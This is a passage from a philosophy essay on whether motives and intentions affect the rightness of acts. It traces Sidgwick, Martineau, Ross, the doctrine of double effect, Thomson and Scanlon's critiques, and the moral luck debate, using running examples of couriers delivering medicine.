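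Mill's reply is most convincing when the motive doesn't affect what the agent goes on to do. If two people each rescue a drowning man and bring him safely ashore, one from pity and the other to impress a fiancée, it is hard to see why only one of them did the right thing.

### Sidgwick on what an agent can choose

Sidgwick distinguished intention from motive differently, since he counted all foreseen consequences as intended. His reason, in the *Methods of Ethics*, was that we can't escape responsibility for a bad result we foresaw by pleading that we didn't desire it. That is true, but someone can accept that we are responsible for foreseen harms while denying that we intend them.

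Sidgwick's usage has the odd result that Ben intends the patient's recovery, because he expects it. A courier who longed for the recovery would intend it too, so whatever makes that courier more admirable must be entirely a matter of motive.

Sidgwick also doubted that people can choose which of their motives to act from. A person can decide to aim at a result, but if the same action will also get her something else she wants, she can't decide to exclude that desire from her motives. Sidgwick was discussing Bentham's example of a malicious prosecutor, but the point also applies to a courier who cares about her patient and wants her fee. She can't stop wanting the fee by resolving to, and it would be absurd to tell her not to deliver the medicine until she had stopped. Sidgwick concluded that right and wrong, strictly speaking, concern intentions, though he agreed that people commonly think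 a motive can make an action better or worse.

### Martineau's ranking of motives

James Martineau, a Unitarian minister and philosopher, thought that moral judgment was about motives. In his view, a person who has to choose is pulled by competing "springs of action" and does right by following the higher one. *The Methods of Ethics* reproduces his ranking of these springs, from lowest to highest.

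| Rank | Springs of action |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Censoriousness, vindictiveness, suspiciousness |
| 2 | Love of ease and sensual pleasure |
| 3 | Bodily appetites |
| 4 | Spontaneous activity |
| 5 | Love of gain |
| 6 | Sympathetic feelings indulged sentimentally |
| 7 | Antipathy, fear, resentment |
| 8 | Love of power, love of liberty |
| 9 | Love of culture |
| 10 | Wonder and admiration |
| 11 | Parental and social affection, generosity, gratitude |
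| 12 | Compassion |
| 13 | Reverence |

On this scale, Ben does right if his only temptation was to stay in bed, because love of gain ranks above love of ease. If he was instead tempted to stay with a friend who needed comforting, he does wrong by going, even though the patient needs the medicine just as much.

Sidgwick thought even reflective people wouldn't agree on a scale of motives like this. Most would put kindness above appetite, but some think the love of fame is among the noblest motives and others find it degrading. He added that moralists disagree just as widely about self-love. Butler seemed to treat it as one of two governing principles in human nature, while Kant, in one of his works, refused to count a person's own happiness as a moral end.

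Motives can also be mixed. An injured man may want to spare his attacker out of pity, but also want to punish him out of both a regard for justice and a desire for revenge. A ranking of single motives doesn't show how pity compares with this mixture of a high motive and a low one. To compare them, the man would have to measure how much of each motive he felt, which Sidgwick thought nobody could do.

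Sidgwick's more serious objection was that the right motive to follow depends on the circumstances. Compassion is second from the top of the table and resentment is near the middle, but if people always followed compassion over resentment, they would often fail to punish crimes they ought to punish. Love of ease is second from the bottom, but someone who is giving up too much rest to make more money ought to follow it.

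Martineau described a ship's captain caught in fog near a shore who is too lazy to slow down, take soundings and blow his whistle. Martineau thought we condemn the captain because he prefers love of ease to fear, and fear is the higher motive. Sidgwick answered that we condemn him because a shipwreck matters so much more than his comfort, and that we would judge differently if there were no such good reason for the fear.

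Sidgwick said that in any serious conflict he would stop comparing the lower motives and ask what each course of action would lead to. He still allowed that the table might be a rough guide to which desires to encourage. This seems fair, since a theory of what makes people admirable can be useful even if it is a bad way to decide what to do when the situation is unclear.

### Useful motives and useful praise

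A utilitarian decides which desires to encourage by their results, and benevolence won't always have the best results. Sidgwick argued in the *Methods of Ethics* that the general happiness can be the test of right conduct without being what people aim at. If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they often act from other motives, a utilitarian should prefer those motives. Bentham had already asked what would become of the species without hunger, sexual desire and the fear of pain. A town that pays fifty people like Ben may get more medicine delivered than one that relies on five saints. Philosophers later developed this idea into motive utilitarianism, which judges motives by their results.

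Sidgwick likewise treated praise as an act, which a utilitarian should perform when it has good effects. According to the *Methods of Ethics*, people need both praise and blame to do their duty as well as they can. Sidgwick recommended praising conduct that tends to produce more happiness than an average person's conduct would in the same circumstances. A utilitarian can also admire a motive that the world needs more of, while disapproving of what it led to in a particular case. This would justify praising Ana for her concern, although her medicine came too late. Praising Ben would probably achieve little, since the fee is enough to motivate him.

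These conclusions are sensible, but they concern whether praising Ana would be useful, while the usual question is whether she deserves praise. If she had died alone beside her van and nobody had ever learned what she was trying to do, nobody could have praised her, but she would have deserved it just as much. Sidgwick could say that the general habit of admiring people like Ana is useful, even if it does no good in a particular case. That would explain why the habit is worth keeping, but not whether Ana deserves the admiration.

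### Which outcome counts

The utilitarians were less clear about which results they meant. Mill's father, James Mill, imagined a doctor who gives a patient a drug that unexpectedly proves fatal. Eggleston (2017), in *Mill's Moral Standard*, sets out the main possibilities for what determines whether the doctor acted rightly: the actual consequences, the consequences he intended, or those that someone with reasonable beliefs would have expected. Mill's best-known formula, that actions are right in proportion as they "tend to promote happiness", doesn't settle which of these he meant. Eggleston thinks the footnote about the tyrant shows that Mill meant intended consequences, and he finds the same view in Mill's discussion of his father's example.

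Sidgwick defined objectively right conduct as whatever will produce the most happiness, which seems to make the doctor's act wrong. But he also wrote that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will most promote happiness. By that standard, withholding the drug would have been wrong. According to Broad (1914), moralists still disagreed about whether to judge acts by their actual or probable consequences.

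In James Mill's example, the difference shows up only after the patient has died. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which it matters beforehand. A doctor has three drugs. Drug A will certainly relieve the patient's illness without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which. Suppose partial relief has a value of 80, a cure 100 and death −1,000.

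| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

B and C each have an expected value of −450, which is half of 100 plus half of −1,000. The doctor should obviously prescribe A. But she knows A won't have the best result, because one of the other drugs would cure the patient. If the right act is the one with the best actual result, she knows that prescribing A is wrong.

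Telling her to choose the drug most likely to have the best result wouldn't help. B and C each have a one-in-two chance of being best and A has none, so she would be gambling with the patient's life if she followed this rule. On these values, B would be a better choice than A only if she were more than 98 per cent sure that B was the cure.

Someone who thinks that actual results determine rightness can reply that we should separate the question of which drug would in fact be best from the question of what the doctor should do without a test that tells B from C. The distinction is reasonable, and the first question matters because it explains why she would welcome the test. But she can answer only the second question when she has to choose, and it is usually what we mean when we ask whether she acted rightly.

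To answer it, we need to know what the doctor knows as well as what the drugs do. One of the two bottles already contains the cure, so the 50 per cent describes what she can know. A pharmacist who knew which bottle held the cure would give it to the patient, and if he prescribed A instead, he would do less good than he knew he could.

Utilitarians can still disagree about whether to judge the doctor's choice by her actual beliefs or by the beliefs her evidence supports. Suppose she misreads a label and becomes certain that B is the cure. B is then the right choice given her beliefs, but a terrible one given her evidence. Judging by the evidence makes it easier to explain why she should have read the label twice. On either view, what happened to the patient isn't enough to show whether she chose rightly.

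Her motive does not affect these calculations. If she prescribes A only to earn her fee, she still makes the right choice, as Ben did when he delivered the medicine.

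## 1930 to 2025: whether a bad intention can make an act wrong

The utilitarians thought that only results could make an act right, so motives could not. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross rejected utilitarianism but agreed that motives don't make an act right. He thought that making a promise usually obliges someone to keep it, even if breaking it would do just as much good. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) also held that it is "not our duty to have certain motives, but to do certain acts".

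Motives mattered to Ross in a different way. Orsi, in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, quotes his remark that when a man pays a debt he ought to pay, this is in itself "no addition to the sum of values in the universe". Any value the payment has of its own comes from the man's motive.

Ross gave his fullest arguments for this view in *The General Nature of What Is Right*. One is that a duty has to be something a person can do when the time comes. Acting from pity doesn't qualify, because it requires thinking that an act would help someone and wanting to help him, and people can't produce that thought or desire at a moment's notice. Ben can deliver the medicine tonight, but he can't decide to care about the patient tonight. He can only cultivate better motives over time. Ross considered this one of a person's most important duties, and a man who pays all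 his debts out of selfishness has neglected it.

Another argument is that duty can't require acting from a sense of duty, which Ross thought was the best motive. Suppose Ana's whole duty is to deliver the medicine from a sense of duty. To do that, she must be moved by the thought that delivering it is her duty. On this theory the thought is false, because delivering it is only part of her duty. If she corrects it to "my duty is to deliver it from a sense of duty", the phrase "a sense of duty" raises the same problem, and so does every further correction. L. A. Reid suggested that she might have two duties, to deliver the medicine and to do so from a sense of duty. Ross answered that the second duty would give her nothing extra to choose. If she is already acting from a sense of duty, she only has to decide what to do, and if she isn't, she can't switch motives at will.

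These are good arguments against requiring a good motive, but much weaker arguments for the view that a bad intention can't make an act wrong. Ben can't make himself feel concern for his patient, but someone planning to kill a patient can usually drop the plan, whatever she feels.

### Anscombe and the man who might go to prison

Elizabeth Anscombe, who also taught at Oxford, thought that some intentions do make acts wrong. In 1956 she opposed the university's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had approved the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She thought that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is murder, even if the end is a quicker peace.

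Anscombe's 1958 article *Modern Moral Philosophy* attacked Sidgwick for counting every foreseen result of an act as intended. She imagined a man who supports a child and has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, which would end his support. On Sidgwick's view, she argued, he would be as responsible for that loss as if he had abandoned the child because he was tired of paying. He would therefore have to weigh the harm to the child against the disgraceful act, and might well conclude that he should commit the act. Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" for views of this kind.

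*Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* (Cavanaugh, 2016) credits the article with introducing double effect into contemporary English-language philosophy. Philippa Foot invented the first runaway-trolley case in 1967 while discussing Anscombe's claim. At the time she denied that the difference between intending and foreseeing mattered, but by 1985 she had changed her mind.

### From Aquinas to the modern conditions

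The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, and that a defender can intend to save himself without intending the attacker's death. This justifies the defender only if he uses no more force than he needs.

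The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern version by Joseph Mangan, from 1949. A person may do something that she expects to have both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
2. she intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. she has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

People often forget the fourth condition. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones might intend only to stop the pain, but he would still have done something terrible. Many defenders add that the agent must look for less harmful ways to achieve the same good. In traditional Catholic versions, no good result can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. In weaker versions, an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that the agent only foresees.

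### Two bombers with the same target

The two bomber pilots are the usual test of the doctrine. In many versions they bomb different targets, so something other than intention might explain why people judge them differently. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, gives them the same target, a military facility next to a children's hospital. Both are fighting in a just war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and expects the children to die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy's government into surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to kill them. In both cases the same children die and the raid wins the war.

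According to the doctrine, the tactical bomber may drop his bombs if the military gain is important enough, but the terror bomber may not. McMahan thinks ordinary beliefs about war depend on this difference. Most people believe that terrorism is almost always wrong but that some wars are justified, although nearly all wars kill innocent people. He argues that if intention is irrelevant, it seems we must either permit terrorism whenever it works as well as an ordinary air raid or become pacifists.

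Some philosophers don't share the intuition. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) discusses critics including Uwe Steinhoff, who sees no difference in permissibility between acts that differ only in intention.

### Whether the children only have to seem dead

In 1981 Jonathan Bennett raised a difficulty with saying that the terror bomber intends his victims' deaths. The bomber needs the enemy to believe that his victims are dead. If the children all survived in a cellar and nobody found out until after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. He could therefore say that he intends them only to seem dead, and that their deaths are a side effect of the one method he has for achieving this. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because what he says he intends is so close to killing.

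A defender can reply that nobody can blow up a hospital full of children and intend only the appearance of death, but must then explain how close an effect has to be to what someone intends to count as intended too. The traditional examples make this hard. Catholic moralists have allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, but not to perform an abortion to save her life. In both operations the surgeon wants to save the woman and knows that the fetus will die. It is hard to see why the death is a means in the abortion but a side effect of removing the womb.

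Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that we ask instead whether the agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The terror bomber does this to the children, even if he only needs them to seem dead, while the tactical bomber has no use for them. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades also uses a person, himself, so we can no longer use double effect to explain why his act is permissible by calling his death a side effect. A more likely explanation is that he consents, which the children haven't done.

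Moschella prefers a narrow account of intention, in which people intend only their ends and the steps they think necessary to reach them. The soldier intends to absorb the shrapnel but not to die. Someone who pushes a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people needs his body to stop it, but doesn't need him to die. Moschella thinks the push isn't intentional killing but is wrong because it is unfair to force him. In several of her examples, she tests whether a harm is intended by asking whether the agent would still have succeeded without it. By that test, Bennett's bomber doesn't seem to intend the children's deaths either, so unfairness would also have to explain why his raid is wrong. That may be the right explanation, but it makes the doctrine much less useful for distinguishing the two pilots.

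### Looking at the patient

Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection applies even when everyone agrees about what the agent intends. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may drop his bombs. Under the doctrine, he may if he means to destroy the facility, but not if he means to kill the children. Thomson thought it absurd to tell him to examine his own intentions for the answer, when he should be thinking about the facility, the hospital and the war.

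She made the same point about a doctor. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. The only doctor available hates him and would give it to him out of revenge. If her intention makes the injection impermissible, the patient has to go on suffering because of her bad character. Thomson concluded that the intention shows something bad about the doctor but has "no bearing on whether it is morally permissible for her to act". She thought that defenders of double effect confuse whether a person may do something with whether she is a bad person for doing it.

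Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, reports a more extreme example from Thomson. Suppose Eisenhower had sent American troops to Normandy to get many of them killed, but with a plan as good as the real one. She thought nobody would have had a reason to cancel the invasion.

The doctor is an imperfect example of double effect, because the doctrine concerns harms and an earlier death may not harm this patient. The case is also medically unusual, because opioids rarely hasten death when doctors adjust the dose carefully, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

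### Deciding and criticising

T. M. Scanlon saw that the patient's wish to die might influence people's reactions, so he used a different example. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, a commander asks the prime minister whether he may bomb a munitions plant. The raid will kill civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. The prime minister wouldn't reply that it depends on which of these results the commander hopes for.

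Scanlon also tried to explain why double effect is so appealing. In one of his cases, a stalled car is carrying medicine to a patient who will die without it. A driver who could easily restart the car should do so. If he hears that another stalled car has medicine for five people, he may help that one instead. But suppose there is no second car, and five people will get the transplants they need if the patient dies. The driver may not leave the patient to die, and the obvious explanation is that he would be intending the patient's death. Scanlon instead argues that each person has a special claim to his own body, so other people's need for the patient's organs can't excuse the driver from helping.

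Scanlon thinks people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a woman breaks a promise for money. A critic can say that she was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But breaking the promise was wrong because she had made it, and she should have been thinking about that. In Scanlon's view, people who accept double effect mistake a criticism of someone's reasoning for the explanation of why the act was wrong.

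Scanlon applies this to the bombers. He says only a military objective can justify killing civilians in war, and frightening the public isn't one. So a raid that kills civilians and achieves nothing except frightening the public is wrong. But if the bombs also destroy a plant important enough to justify the deaths, the raid is permissible. This seems to mean that McMahan's terror bomber may drop his bombs, though he is a worse man than the tactical bomber.

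Scanlon still allowed intention to matter in some cases, which Lillehammer (2010) describes in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, drawing on Scanlon's book *Moral Dimensions* (2008). A person's intention can help predict what he will do next, and it can affect what his act means to other people. If a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit her money, she may be generous to him only because she believes him. In Scanlon's earlier paper, a friend listens to someone's troubles with apparent sympathy while planning to use them in a comic novel. Scanlon thinks the deception makes these acts wrong, and that the intention matters only because the person is hiding it.

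In an argument similar to Ross's, he also argues that questions about what a person may do apply only to options she can choose, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason.

### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson misunderstood the role of intention in the doctrine. He distinguishes types of act from tokens, which are particular acts by particular people. Giving a drug to relieve pain is a type, and the vengeful doctor's injection tonight is a token. If the doctrine applies to types, a hospital can permit the injection as pain relief without asking how each doctor feels. But then the doctor's hatred would not affect whether she may give the injection, which is most of what Thomson wanted to show.

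McMahan concedes less. He says people who want to act permissibly don't usually need to inspect their intentions, because they haven't yet decided what to do. The terror bomber has decided, and may want to know whether it is permissible to drop the bombs for the reason he has in mind, which McMahan says it is not. But McMahan doesn't require admirable reasons. It is permissible to refrain from stealing only out of fear of prison, and by the same standard Ben is permitted to deliver medicine only for the fee.

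McMahan challenges Scanlon's argument about choice by imagining a man who could easily save a stranger but would gain nothing by it, and who doesn't see her need as a reason to help. If he can't choose to see it as a reason, he can't choose to save her, and Scanlon's principle seems to imply that he may let her die. McMahan thinks this shows that the principle is false, since the man should have thought harder.

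Cavanaugh answers that the vengeful doctor can't get rid of her hatred tonight but could once have avoided it. He cites Aquinas's example of a man who has a duty to give alms but would do so only to show off. The man does wrong whether or not he gives, unless he drops the bad intention. Cavanaugh thinks the doctor has put herself in a similar position. That may be so, but it leaves open whether she should give the injection.

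McMahan's view is more helpful to the hospital, because he thinks we have much less reason to prevent other people's bad intentions than to prevent harm. A commander choosing between a well-meaning but incompetent pilot and a skilled terror bomber may send the terror bomber, even though the terror bomber will act wrongly. McMahan would also save 101 people from accidentally falling off a cliff rather than 100 others from being pushed. On this view, the hospital can let the doctor treat her patient.

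Holton agrees that the hospital might reluctantly do this, but he thinks a prosecutor could then charge the doctor with murder. Many words we use to condemn acts imply an intention. Killing can be unintentional, for example, but murder and fraud can't. Lillehammer describes someone who tells a friend's embarrassing secret just to humiliate him. The intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and it seems strange to look for a deeper explanation of what is wrong with it.

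Holton also doubts that people deciding what to do should always look at their circumstances rather than their own intentions. Officials who reconsidered torture after 2001 persuaded themselves that their methods didn't count as torture. They would have done better to keep to an earlier resolution not to torture, which would have meant paying attention to what they were trying to do. Holton admits that this alone doesn't show that intention affects permissibility.

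McMahan's best argument against Scanlon involves a third pilot, whose enemy will surrender automatically if public support for its war falls below a certain level. He bombs a district full of the war's supporters, and their deaths reduce support to below that level. McMahan asks why a pilot may kill civilians as a by-product of gaining a military advantage, which matters only because it helps to win the war, but may not kill them when their deaths win it directly. If intention is irrelevant, the only difference is whether the deaths cause the victory or are another effect of the raid that causes it, and McMahan doubts that this could matter so much. Scanlon had already suggested a possible answer, that the benefits of someone's death generally can't justify killing him. But he admitted that one of Thomson's trolley cases made this rule hard to formulate.

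### Kamm's triple effect

In the standard trolley case, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think she may do this. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the diverted trolley would kill them from the other direction if it didn't hit the man and stop. Thomson thought that a bit of extra track couldn't make a major moral difference, and Scanlon agreed. But in Loop the bystander seems to be using the man's death as a means of saving the five, which the doctrine of double effect rules out.

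Frances Kamm replied that doing something because it will have an effect differs from doing it in order to produce that effect. In her example, a host wants to give a party for fun, but wouldn't if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help her. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but she isn't trying to make them feel that way. In Loop, the bystander diverts the trolley to remove the threat to the five, which creates a new threat to them from the other side. She goes ahead because the man's body will stop the trolley, but she needn't be aiming to hit him. Kamm calls her principle the doctrine of triple effect because it adds effects of this kind to those the agent intends or merely foresees.

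McMahan thinks that Michael Otsuka has refuted this, and that diverting the trolley in Loop is wrong anyway. He asks what the bystander should do if she finds that she can free the man in time. If she refuses because the five need his body on the track, it is hard to deny that she is using him. Kamm's distinction could still describe a bystander who would free him, but she would have to accept that the five will die after all.

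Kamm doesn't defend the traditional verdict on the terror bomber. She argues that if a tactical bomber could permissibly drop the same bombs, the children have no right that the pilot act for better reasons. McMahan answers with the case of a man whose enemy is about to murder him. A bystander could save him only by firing a gun that would break several of her own bones, so she may let him die. Instead she shoots him herself, to keep his organs fit for transplant. He would have died at about the same time anyway, but it still seems that he had a right that she not kill him. Kamm agrees that killing is often worse than letting die. McMahan suggests that if a person's rights can depend on whether the agent kills or lets die, they may also depend on the agent's intention.

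### Natural law and professional codes in the 2020s

Moschella argues that critics find double effect arbitrary because they detach it from natural-law theory. In her version, life, knowledge, friendship and several other goods are valuable in themselves, and nobody may intentionally destroy them. People can't avoid damaging these goods as a side effect, since even spending an evening on work can do some harm to a friendship. An absolute ban can therefore cover only what people intend. She adds that what people choose shapes their character in a way that what they merely accept as a side effect does not.

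Stephen Kershnar and Robert Kelly had argued that double effect is either false or unimportant, since infringing someone's rights is wrong whether or not the agent intends it. Moschella agrees that people can violate rights through side effects they unfairly accept. Her ban applies to intentional harm to basic goods, which is a separate wrong.

Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, replies that doctors and soldiers use double effect without any natural-law theory. He finds the principle in the American Medical Association's code of ethics and the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war. So people can follow the principle without the theory, but he concedes that its justification might still depend on the theory.

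Wołk defends Scanlon's criticism, but only as a criticism of absolute versions of the doctrine. He says the critics of Scanlon he discusses all hold more moderate views, although Moschella's ban on intentional killing looks absolute. He also considers Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's example of a pilot who is like Ben, except that his work kills people. The pilot bombs a munitions factory purely for money and doesn't care about the civilians nearby. Wołk thinks the pilot acts permissibly but still deserves blame.

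### What they would conclude about Cara

Cara, who tried to poison her patient and cured him, closely resembles Alfred, a character in one of Thomson's examples. Alfred wants his wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought it is permissible for Alfred to give it to her, because permissibility, in her view, doesn't depend on intentions or beliefs. She would presumably say the same about Cara.

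Scanlon could disagree with her here without giving up his view of intention, since his principles forbid acts that one could reasonably expect to kill someone. They would forbid handing over the bottle even if Cara had wished the patient well. In his later work, Ross also made a person's duty depend on what she thinks her act will do. On both views Cara acted wrongly, but not because she wished to kill.

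Anscombe would condemn Cara's act as an attempt to kill an innocent person. McMahan would say that she may not hand over the bottle with the intention of killing, though someone with an acceptable intention may. He also distinguishes between what is permissible given the facts, given the evidence and given the agent's beliefs. He thinks there is no single answer for people like Alfred. Cara's case is a poor test of whether intention matters, because most views can condemn her on the basis of her false belief alone. The bombers' case is a better test, because the bombers have the same beliefs about what their bombs will do.

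Thomson and McMahan would agree that a bystander who knew what was in the bottle should let Cara hand it over. If the medicine belonged to her and was too rare and expensive for anyone to demand it, McMahan's reasoning about Alfred implies that the bystander should also encourage her, even though she believes she is committing murder.

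## 1976 to 2001: moral luck, and two attempts at a single standard

The two bombers have different intentions but get the same results. Other cases keep the intention the same and change the result. Suppose another courier is as concerned for the patient as Ana and drives an equally reliable van, but hers doesn't break down. Most people would be more grateful to her than to Ana, though neither controlled whether her van broke down.

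Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), thought that everyone judges people partly by results and nobody likes to admit it. We agree in the abstract that praise and blame should depend on intention, because results depend on fortune, but in almost every particular case the result changes how we feel about the person. For example, we tell a friend who tried and failed to get us a job that we are as grateful as if he had succeeded, but Smith says we should not entirely believe such statements.

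Smith's best example is a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a street without looking. He deserves some punishment even if the stone hits nobody. If it killed someone, he could be executed under the old law of Scotland, which Smith found excessive but not wholly inconsistent with our feelings. Hanging him for a stone that landed harmlessly would shock everyone, though he was just as careless.

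Smith explained the habit by how gratitude and resentment work. Anything that causes us pleasure or pain can provoke them, even a stone that hurts us. A friend who tries to help and fails hasn't given us the pleasure that provokes gratitude, so we feel less of it. A great benefit, meanwhile, casts "a shadow of merit" over someone who didn't intend it. The patient may well feel grateful to Ben, and even to Cara until he learns what she thought was in the bottle.

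Smith also thought the habit was useful. If people resented bad intentions as fiercely as bad deeds, "every court of judicature would become a real inquisition". And if people could earn full applause by wishing others well, they might never help them. These are good reasons for courts to wait for a deed before punishing anyone, and for the rest of us to admire achievement. They don't show that the man whose stone killed someone deserves more blame, and Smith didn't claim they did.

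### Two drivers

The modern debate began in 1976 with a pair of papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" and expected it to sound like a contradiction.

In Williams's paper, which the Information Philosopher reproduces, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel worse than a passenger beside him, a feeling Williams calls agent-regret. People will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he cheered up too easily. He may want to do something for the child's family himself, even if the insurance has already paid. Smith had described the same feeling in someone who kills by accident.

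Williams's other main example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art without knowing whether he is good enough. Williams argued that only success could justify this choice, and that even success might not justify it to his family. The painter would learn that he had been wrong if he turned out to be a bad painter, but he would never find out whether he had been wrong if an injury on the way to Tahiti stopped him from ever painting again.

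Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, replied that the painter's feelings about his choice needn't be moral ones. He thought negligent drivers made a better example. Suppose two drivers have both neglected to have their brakes checked. One can't stop in time when a child runs in front of him, and the child is killed. The other gets home safely. The first will blame himself for the death, while the second will blame himself only slightly for forgetting the brakes, if he thinks about it at all. Yet they were equally negligent, and neither controlled where the child ran.

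Nagel argues that we can predict the difference in judgment before we know the result, so it doesn't just come from shock. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, as he races upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't.

Nagel suggests that in cases like these, our judgments of culpability seem to follow the product of the person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. That can't be quite right, because although it correctly assigns no culpability to the blameless lorry driver, it also assigns none to a would-be murderer whose bullet hits a passing bird. Adding fault and harm would make the would-be murderer culpable, but it would make the driver culpable too. Multiplying fault by one plus the harm would fit our reactions in both cases, but that wouldn't show that those reactions are justified.

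### Four kinds of luck

The obvious response is to judge both drivers only by what they controlled. Nagel thought that anyone who starts discounting the effects of luck will find it hard to stop, because luck affects much more than results.

Luck affects the circumstances people face. A man who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if his business hadn't taken him out of Germany in 1930. Luck also affects temperament, since nobody chooses to be born timid or envious, and Nagel calls this constitutive luck. Finally, luck affects the earlier events that cause a person's choices, which is the old problem of free will. If we refuse to judge people for anything that depends on these kinds of luck, Nagel says, the area left for judgment shrinks "to an extensionless point". He thinks that in a sense the problem has no solution.

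### Whether the unlucky driver is more to blame

One reply is that results change only what we know about people. We can't see how determined a would-be murderer was, but killing his victim is some evidence that he meant it, while a miss may mean that he flinched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) attributes versions of this argument to several philosophers, including Norvin Richards, who extends it to luck in circumstances. What people do is often our best evidence of what they would have done in different circumstances.

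This works better for murderers than for drivers. We can't learn how often a driver has his brakes checked from the fact that a child ran into the road, though experiments suggest that people judge an act more negligent when it ends badly. In Nagel's example we already know that the two drivers were equally negligent, so missing evidence can't justify blaming one of them more.

Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, also denies that what people deserve depends on lucky or unlucky outcomes. He treats finding things out as an inseparable part of moral responsibility. On that approach, both drivers were at fault for not checking their brakes, and they were equally guilty before either left home.

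Michael Zimmerman replies that people can be responsible for more things without being more blameworthy. Only one driver is responsible for a death, but both are equally to blame. This seems right about Ana too. Only the courier whose van kept going is responsible for a recovery, but Ana deserves just as much credit.

Zimmerman applies the idea to every kind of luck, with a possible exception for traits so basic that the person couldn't have existed without them. In one example, George shoots Henry, who has insulted him. Georg doesn't shoot Henrik, but only because Georg is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. If Georg would freely have killed Henrik after hearing them, Zimmerman thinks he is as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing he is to blame for. Nathan Hanna offers the counterexample of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and so never developed the character to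 resist a tyrant. She would collaborate with the Nazis if she lived under them, but it seems wrong to blame her as much as someone who did.

Other philosophers accept that luck can make a person more blameworthy. Michael Moore points out that we resent people more, and feel guiltier ourselves, when harm results. He thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more to blame. He also thinks we misuse the word "luck" when we apply it to ordinary success, such as when we call a gunman lucky to hit his target just because no hurricane blew the bullet away.

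The guilt has another explanation, though. The driver who killed a child owes the family an apology and probably much more, while the other driver owes nobody anything. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires. We would think badly of a driver who lacked this virtue and said he was no worse than thousands of others with bad brakes, even if that was true. Critics answer that we not only want him to blame himself more but also blame him more ourselves. We often do, but Smith's explanation of why gives no reason to think we are right.

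We still need to answer Nagel's challenge and explain why we should ignore luck in results but not luck in character or circumstances. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach who has to choose who takes the last shot in a tied game. We judge her choice by what she knew about her players, and it doesn't become a worse choice if the ball bounces off the rim. We can also call it a good choice even though she was lucky to be born with good judgment. We can judge moral choices in the same way. The two drivers deserve the same blame because they made the same choice, whereas Jenny never made the collaborator's choice. This position requires giving up the principle that nobody can be judged for anything that depends on luck, but Nagel himself showed that the principle would leave little for us to judge.

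### Judging motives by their results

On the account so far, results affect what a person has done and what he owes others, while his choice and his reasons for it determine how much blame he deserves. Mill had similarly distinguished between judging an act and judging the agent. Some philosophers have wanted a single standard, and have judged either motives by their results or acts by their motives.

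Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, developed the first idea from suggestions in Bentham and Sidgwick. According to motive utilitarianism, one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful, meaning that it produces more happiness. Adams argued that the most useful motives are sometimes not the ones that lead to the most useful acts.

His example is Jack, an art lover on his first visit to the cathedral at Chartres. Jack meant to stay for the morning but has stayed all day. He will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding somewhere to sleep. He is now looking at the carvings on the choir screen, which he isn't enjoying much and won't remember well. He knows he would be happier on the whole if he left, but he wants to see everything.

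Suppose Jack's enthusiasm makes the visit worth 100 to him, and staying too long takes away 20, leaving 80. If he had cared more about using his time well, he would have left when he should, but he would have enjoyed the cathedral less, and the visit would have been worth only 60. His enthusiasm is therefore the better motive. But staying is the wrong act by utilitarian standards, because he could leave and avoid losing some of the 20.

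A utilitarian might reply that staying is part of having a good motive and shouldn't be judged separately, just as we don't say that someone was right to jump from a burning building but wrong to hit the ground. Adams answers that a person who has jumped can't decide not to land, whereas Jack can leave at any time but doesn't want to.

### Doing more good by not calculating

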